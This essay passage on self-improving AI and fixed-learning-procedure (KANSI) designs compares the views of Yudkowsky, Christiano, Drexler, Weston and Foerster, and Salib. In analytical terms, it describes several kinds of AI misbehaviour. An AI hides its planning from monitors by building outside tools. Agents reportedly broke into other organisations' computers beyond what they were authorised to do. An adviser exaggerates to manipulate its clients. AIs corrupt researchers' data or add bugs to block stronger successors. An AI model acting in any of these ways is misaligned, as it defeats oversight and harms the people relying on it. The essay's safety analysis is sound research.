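Another is ontology identification, finding the parts of an AI's picture of the world that correspond to the things people care about. Suppose an AI with the goal of keeping a lake full of water switches from modelling water as a liquid to modelling it as molecules. Its builders need to know what "water" refers to in the new picture, which is easier if they know how the system represents things. Yudkowsky also thinks it would be easier to limit dangerous capabilities, presumably because the system couldn't rewrite itself to get them.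 It might still acquire them through ordinary learning.

A KANSI system gives up whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and Yudkowsky says nobody knows how much that is. If the loss is small, a careful team could build a KANSI system before anyone else builds something more dangerous, but if it is large, a less careful team would overtake them. He gives this as one reason why MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute, does not restrict its research to KANSI designs. The hyperagents' gains levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the loss may have been small so far. But AI companies are handing more of their research to AI systems and evidently don't expect it to stay small.

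### The calculator problem

Yudkowsky warns that intending to build a KANSI system is not enough to get one. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently from the way brains do it. An AI that would prefer to think differently might also build outside tools. Its builders would have to supervise it constantly to catch this, and Yudkowsky expects they would still miss some cases.

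Suppose a team monitors how its AI plans deliveries. The AI finds its own method slow and writes a program that searches for routes in another way. The monitor now shows only that the AI called a program and received an answer. The learning procedure hasn't changed, but the planning that the team meant to watch now happens inside the program.

A pocket calculator does no harm because anyone can check its answers. A short route-planning program is probably harmless too, if the team can read and test it separately. The benefits of a KANSI design disappear when the tool is something people can't check, such as a second neural network that the AI has trained. Forbidding all outside tools would stop the AI from writing programs, which is a large part of what people want AI systems to do. A workable rule would therefore have to specify which tools are acceptable, and someone would have to enforce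 it on a system that may be better at programming than its supervisors.

Yudkowsky suggests reducing the AI's motive instead. If the way it thinks is close to the way it would choose to think, it has less reason to build substitutes. This is sensible, but it means even a KANSI project needs some of the research on reflective stability that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. He describes current understanding of that subject as very primitive.

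### Is self-modification a separate problem?

In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that he saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing AI. Researchers already use powerful computational tools, and he expected these to improve until human involvement no longer helped. Depending on what the tools are like, people could end up understanding AI better or worse.

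Christiano is right that it matters little whether a system edits its own files or designs a separate successor. But his remark about tools also contains a useful distinction, which is whether people can read the result. Automated searches produced both Lion and Disco103, but people can read only Lion.

His main argument is that if people have solved alignment for one year's AI systems, those systems can help design the next year's without making alignment significantly harder. An AI that does what people want would presumably also help them keep its successor under control.

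This works if "solved" covers the AI's research as well as its other behaviour. An AI could be a trustworthy translator and still be poor at noticing a flaw in a new training method. Small risks of failure can also accumulate. If each generation independently has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, the chance that every generation succeeds is about 60% over ten generations and about 36% over twenty. Christiano grants that keeping up with many redesigns makes the problem materially harder, especially if the safety methods depend on details of the old design. He sees this as an ordinary trade of efficiency for safety, whereas Yudkowsky treats it as a difference in kind.

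Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI to a rocket, which he said is harder to steer than to fuel. His example was Eurisko, an early AI program that improved itself to some extent, but whose creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. Yudkowsky thought it extremely probable that AI systems that design algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment.

That claim is too strong. Christiano gave a better reason to expect a gap. Researchers can test whether a new algorithm scores higher, but they may need human judgement to tell whether it is safe. Human judgement is slow and hard to turn into a precise target. He pointed out that this suggests people will be comparatively better at alignment work, but it doesn't imply that AI will be useless at it.

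He added that if alignment is the harder problem, AI help only makes everything happen faster. But this is true only if AI speeds up work on alignment and work on dangerous systems about equally. Suppose that without AI help, people would need five years to build a dangerous system and four years to learn how to control it. If AI makes the first task ten times as fast and the second twice as fast, the dangerous system arrives after six months and the means of controlling it after two years, so people lose their one-year lead even though AI helped with both tasks.

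The two also disagreed about what happens if an AI starts designing other AIs without permission. Christiano thought people would already have lost by then, since their AI was doing things they didn't want, and that self-modification would matter separately only if the new systems became powerful very quickly. But he was treating failure as all or nothing. A team might catch a misbehaving AI and switch it off, whereas a hidden successor on another computer would be much harder to deal with, even if it improved slowly.

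### Where gradient descent belongs

Yudkowsky conceded that one can describe a neural network undergoing gradient descent as "improving itself". He denied that this matters, because it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. His distinction therefore depends on whether people still understand the algorithm after the change. This is more useful than asking only whether a system changes itself, and it partly answers Christiano.

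Some researchers count gradient descent as self-improvement. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts the meanings of self-improvement by what a system can change and lists ordinary training first.

| Kind of self-improvement | What the system can change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, such as gradient descent | Weights |
| Training on its own answers or actions | Weights, training data |
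| Setting its own tasks | Weights, training data |
| Judging its own work | Weights, training data, objective |
| Redesigning its algorithm or structure | Weights, objective, architecture, code |
| Recursive self-improvement | All of these |

A fixed learner can belong to any of the first three rows. AlphaGo Zero, for example, generated its own training games, but the procedure it used never changed. The fourth row is harder to classify. If a model scores its own answers and then trains on those scores, the instruction to ask the model for a score stays the same, but the standard the model applies changes as its weights change. A builder could then truthfully say that the code hadn't changed, even though the system's objective had drifted.

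Another commenter on the Arbital entry raised a related case, an agent that keeps replacing its features (the properties it uses to describe its data) with better ones. The commenter thought such an agent might even become an AGI and asked whether it would count as self-modifying, but nobody there answered.

By the definitions used here, an agent that replaces its features doesn't change its learning procedure as long as the rule for finding features stays fixed. Neural networks already learn features during training. But if the builders' monitor looks for the old features, it will stop working as the agent replaces them. The agent could meet Yudkowsky's condition that people understand the algorithm and still make the monitoring that was supposed to keep the design safe fail.

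### A known procedure and an unreadable network

Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano assumed that a KANSI system would have a "reasonably transparent and known" representation of the world, so that people could monitor its thoughts. Understanding the learning algorithm does not make that representation transparent. A reader explains why, using the fact that tyres are usually black, in a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an online essay about whether an elegant algorithm would make AI safe.

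If the programmers write this fact about tyres into the source code, they have to write in millions of others too, and the code becomes enormous and unreadable. Otherwise, the code must describe an algorithm that learns about tyres for itself. That algorithm may be short and clear, but so was the one that trained the language model GPT-3, and the commenter says Yudkowsky has always considered GPT-3 inscrutable.

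The essay itself reaches a similar conclusion from a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A language model's training algorithm is fairly simple, but people use the trained model, which is highly complicated. According to the essay, even a beautiful short algorithm for intelligence would turn itself into something that looks like noise, and starting from a short algorithm probably wouldn't make AI any safer.

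*Glass box learners want to be black box* presents this as intuitive speculation, and Legg's theorem supports only part of it. The theorem implies that a capable system has to be large, but something large can still be readable. A phone book for a big city is long and hard to shorten, yet anyone can look up a number in it. NARS would store the colour of tyres as a belief with its own two numbers, which its designer could find and explain. A neural network usually doesn't store a fact in a single place. A fixed procedure that produced separate, labelled beliefs might therefore be much safer to monitor than gradient descent, if somebody could make it work as well.

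Knowing the learning procedure doesn't reveal what a network is trying to do. In the first stage of a language model's training, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. Everyone who trains these models knows the formula, but a network with a low loss may have picked up aims of its own that happened to go along with good predictions in training.

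*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment on a much smaller system that shows how this can happen. An AI in a virtual world was rewarded only for opening locked chests, and each key it collected could open one chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The experimenters then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were worthless. The experimenters had written the reward and knew the training method, but they would not have learned from either that the AI had come to value keys.

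Researchers can look inside networks for such aims, but so far they have recovered only parts of what a large network has learned. Schut and colleagues found patterns in AlphaZero's network and turned them into chess puzzles. In 2026, Luo worked out what Disco103's memory was useful for, though not how its weights use it. Partial understanding can still be useful, because reliably recognising one dangerous type of plan may be enough to stop it. But a monitor can't rule out plans that use concepts nobody has found yet.

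### Monitoring what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to follow their thinking. Reading this text takes no special knowledge of the network. But a fixed training procedure can make the text less informative while making the answers better. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not directly encourage reasoning that is honest, complete or even readable. Weston and Foerster list drift away from human reasoning as an open problem for this type of training.

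The 2026 paper *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, discussed earlier, gives some evidence that the problem is real, since on some tasks the written reasoning seems to have contributed little to the gains in accuracy. A supervisor who reads such text can learn little about how the model arrived at its answer. On a long task, however, a model may have to write down intermediate results to keep track of them, and a supervisor who reads them could notice a plan to break a rule. The supervisor would still have to test whether the text reveals such plans after each round of training, even if the training method stays the same.

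Dangerous behaviour also doesn't require a new way of learning. In 2026 AI companies reported that agents had gone beyond what their developers had authorised, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. The behaviour they described didn't require an agent to change its learning procedure. A model that has already learned to find security flaws can exploit one with its weights frozen. These incidents show that fixing the learning procedure is not enough by itself to make AI safe. They don't show that a real KANSI project would fail, because such a project would include closer monitoring, and AI systems had probably helped to develop the models involved in the incidents.

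A well-understood procedure can still rule out some specific failures. A commenter on the essay gives the example of an AI whose estimates of value have an upper limit, so nobody could manipulate it by promising an astronomically large reward with a tiny probability. But the commenter also warns that understanding an AI often just means knowing how it will kill you. The understanding is useful only if it leads someone to change the design, and it can also help people make the system more powerful.

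For testing, freezing the weights is worth more than fixing the learning procedure. A KANSI system that keeps learning may behave differently on Friday from the version its team tested on Monday. If θ stays fixed as well, the team can repeat Monday's tests, and anything they found out about the network still applies. They may still have missed an input that sets off bad behaviour, as KataGo's developers did, but the system won't acquire new weaknesses while they look. (A system that keeps notes or builds tools can change its behaviour in other ways, so the team would have to control those too.)

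### Automating research without a self-modifying agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, centers his proposal on separating a finished system from the process that improves it. He argues that people confuse learning with competence because the two go together in humans. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve difficult problems. In software the separation is routine, since one system can do the training while each released product stays unchanged.

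Wang made a similar distinction to reserve the word "intelligence" for learning. Drexler uses it to argue that a very capable product doesn't need to be able to improve itself. A translation system might know a lot about chemistry and history, but it would use this knowledge only to translate, and a separate development system would produce the next version.

Drexler expects AI to take over AI research gradually, task by task, as it takes over other human work. One system might look for better training algorithms, another might design chips, and a third might run tests. Together they could improve AI at a pace with no obvious limit, although none of them would be a self-improving agent. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. He thinks a self-modifying agent would be harder to build and would offer customers little that these services couldn't.

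This arrangement is not a KANSI design, because the procedure for training new systems keeps changing, and Drexler doesn't rely on people understanding every part. He says a system can be transparent even if its components are opaque. Developers can control a component's inputs and size, and whether it can change. They can also have independent systems compete with it and look for its mistakes.

The objective matters too, as one of Drexler's examples shows. Suppose an AI adviser has a plan that would be worth 100 points to a client. The client will accept with a probability of 50% if the adviser describes the plan honestly, and 90% if it exaggerates. An adviser trained to maximise the expected result will exaggerate, because that scores 0.9 × 100 = 90 instead of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Drexler proposes training it to maximise the result on the assumption that the client accepts. Both descriptions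 then score 100, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. He admits that competition may favour advisers that tell clients what they want to hear. The adviser may also have learned a different aim from the one its makers chose, as the AI that valued keys did.

In Drexler's scheme, people who take part in this research may slow it down, but others could supervise it from outside without delaying it, by setting its goals, assessing its results and watching for trouble. This is plausible when the results are easy to judge. But suppose the research systems produce a new training method every hour and an engineer needs a week to understand one. By the time the engineer understands the first, 168 more have arrived. The company then has to wait, hire many more engineers or approve methods based on their test scores. Drexler thinks basic research needs little supervision because it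 has no direct effect on the world, but a hidden flaw in a training method can end up in every product that uses it.

He thought general-purpose agents had no natural role in AI research, but AI companies now use general language models to write code, run experiments and review results. He was right that improvement need not happen inside a single self-modifying system, as AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training show. But if the same model does the research and checks it, the checks are less independent than he wanted.

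Drexler also argued that training components to be efficient would leave them "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument is reasonable for behaviour that wastes computing power, but it doesn't apply when breaking a rule helps an agent finish its task. Stronger training on the task could then make the agent more likely to break the rule. Drexler accepts that his services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent, though he hopes they would also make it easier to defend against one.

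### Keeping people in the loop

Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, want people to take part in the research itself. They propose building AI systems that are good at working with human researchers, from choosing a problem to designing experiments and writing up the results. Their aim is to improve the research rather than to produce more papers with fewer people. They call the approach co-improvement because the work should also make the people more capable.

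They expect this approach to be faster than leaving AI to improve itself, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They point out that researchers took many wrong turns on the way to past advances in AI, so even modest help finding the right direction could save a lot of time. They also expect this approach to be safer, because people can steer at every step.

The case for speed is the weaker of the two. Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiment comparing mixed teams with AI working alone. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and at some point waiting for a person to catch up would slow the research down. A company under pressure from competitors would then have a reason to stop waiting. Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their proposal may only postpone the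 question of whether people can understand the changes it makes.

Still, they treat human understanding as something AI could improve, more than Yudkowsky or Drexler does. A KANSI design minimizes changes to the learning procedure so that people's existing knowledge stays sufficient. Drexler's proposal for AI services lets the procedure change and controls the results. Co-improvement is supposed to let the procedure change at a pace people can follow.

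Researchers could test whether helping to develop a training method gives people a better understanding of it. One group of engineers could develop a new method with an AI, while another group receives the finished method with documentation. Both groups would then explain why the method works and predict where it will fail. If the first group did no better, taking part in the research would have added little to their understanding. Weston and Foerster call for new benchmarks of how well AI collaborates on research, and this test could be one of them.

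### An AI with reasons not to improve itself

All these proposals depend on what people decide to build or allow. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI systems might decline to improve themselves out of self-interest. If a more capable AI with different goals would threaten people, it would also threaten the less capable AI that created it.

He imagines an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. Because it earned its rewards by bending metal, it came to value bending metal itself. It could train a stronger version of itself with the same reward, but the stronger version might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The two AIs would then compete for the world's metal. Copying the reward formula into the new system doesn't solve this, because the first AI's actual values are somewhere in its weights, and it may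 be no better at reading them than people are. Unreadable networks would therefore hinder self-improvement as well as human supervision.

According to Salib, how far an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Recognising the danger seems easiest, since most people can do it. Few people can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI gains the abilities in that order, it will stop at roughly the human level until it has solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first. AI would improve itself straight to the limit only if it learned to align its successors before it recognised the danger. Salib thinks this is unlikely, and that if alignment were that easy, people would probably have solved it too.

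The argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals, cares what happens to them after it changes, and can refuse to cooperate. The Hyperagents system edited itself because it was instructed to. Salib acknowledges that people might improve AI using systems that are unaware of their own goals, and calls this a serious danger, but his argument doesn't cover it. Even an agent with lasting goals might accept some risk to them if the extra ability were valuable enough. People regularly do this when they choose an education that may change what they want from life.

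Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human abilities, "at least if the AIs have their way". AI systems now do a growing share of the research on their successors, and there is no public sign that any reluctance on their part has slowed it. This counts against his prediction but doesn't refute it, because the companies decide what the systems work on.

He also suggests that several such AIs could cooperate to stop people from building stronger ones, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. People would then have lost control of AI research, even if the AIs' learning procedures stayed fixed for years and people understood them perfectly well.
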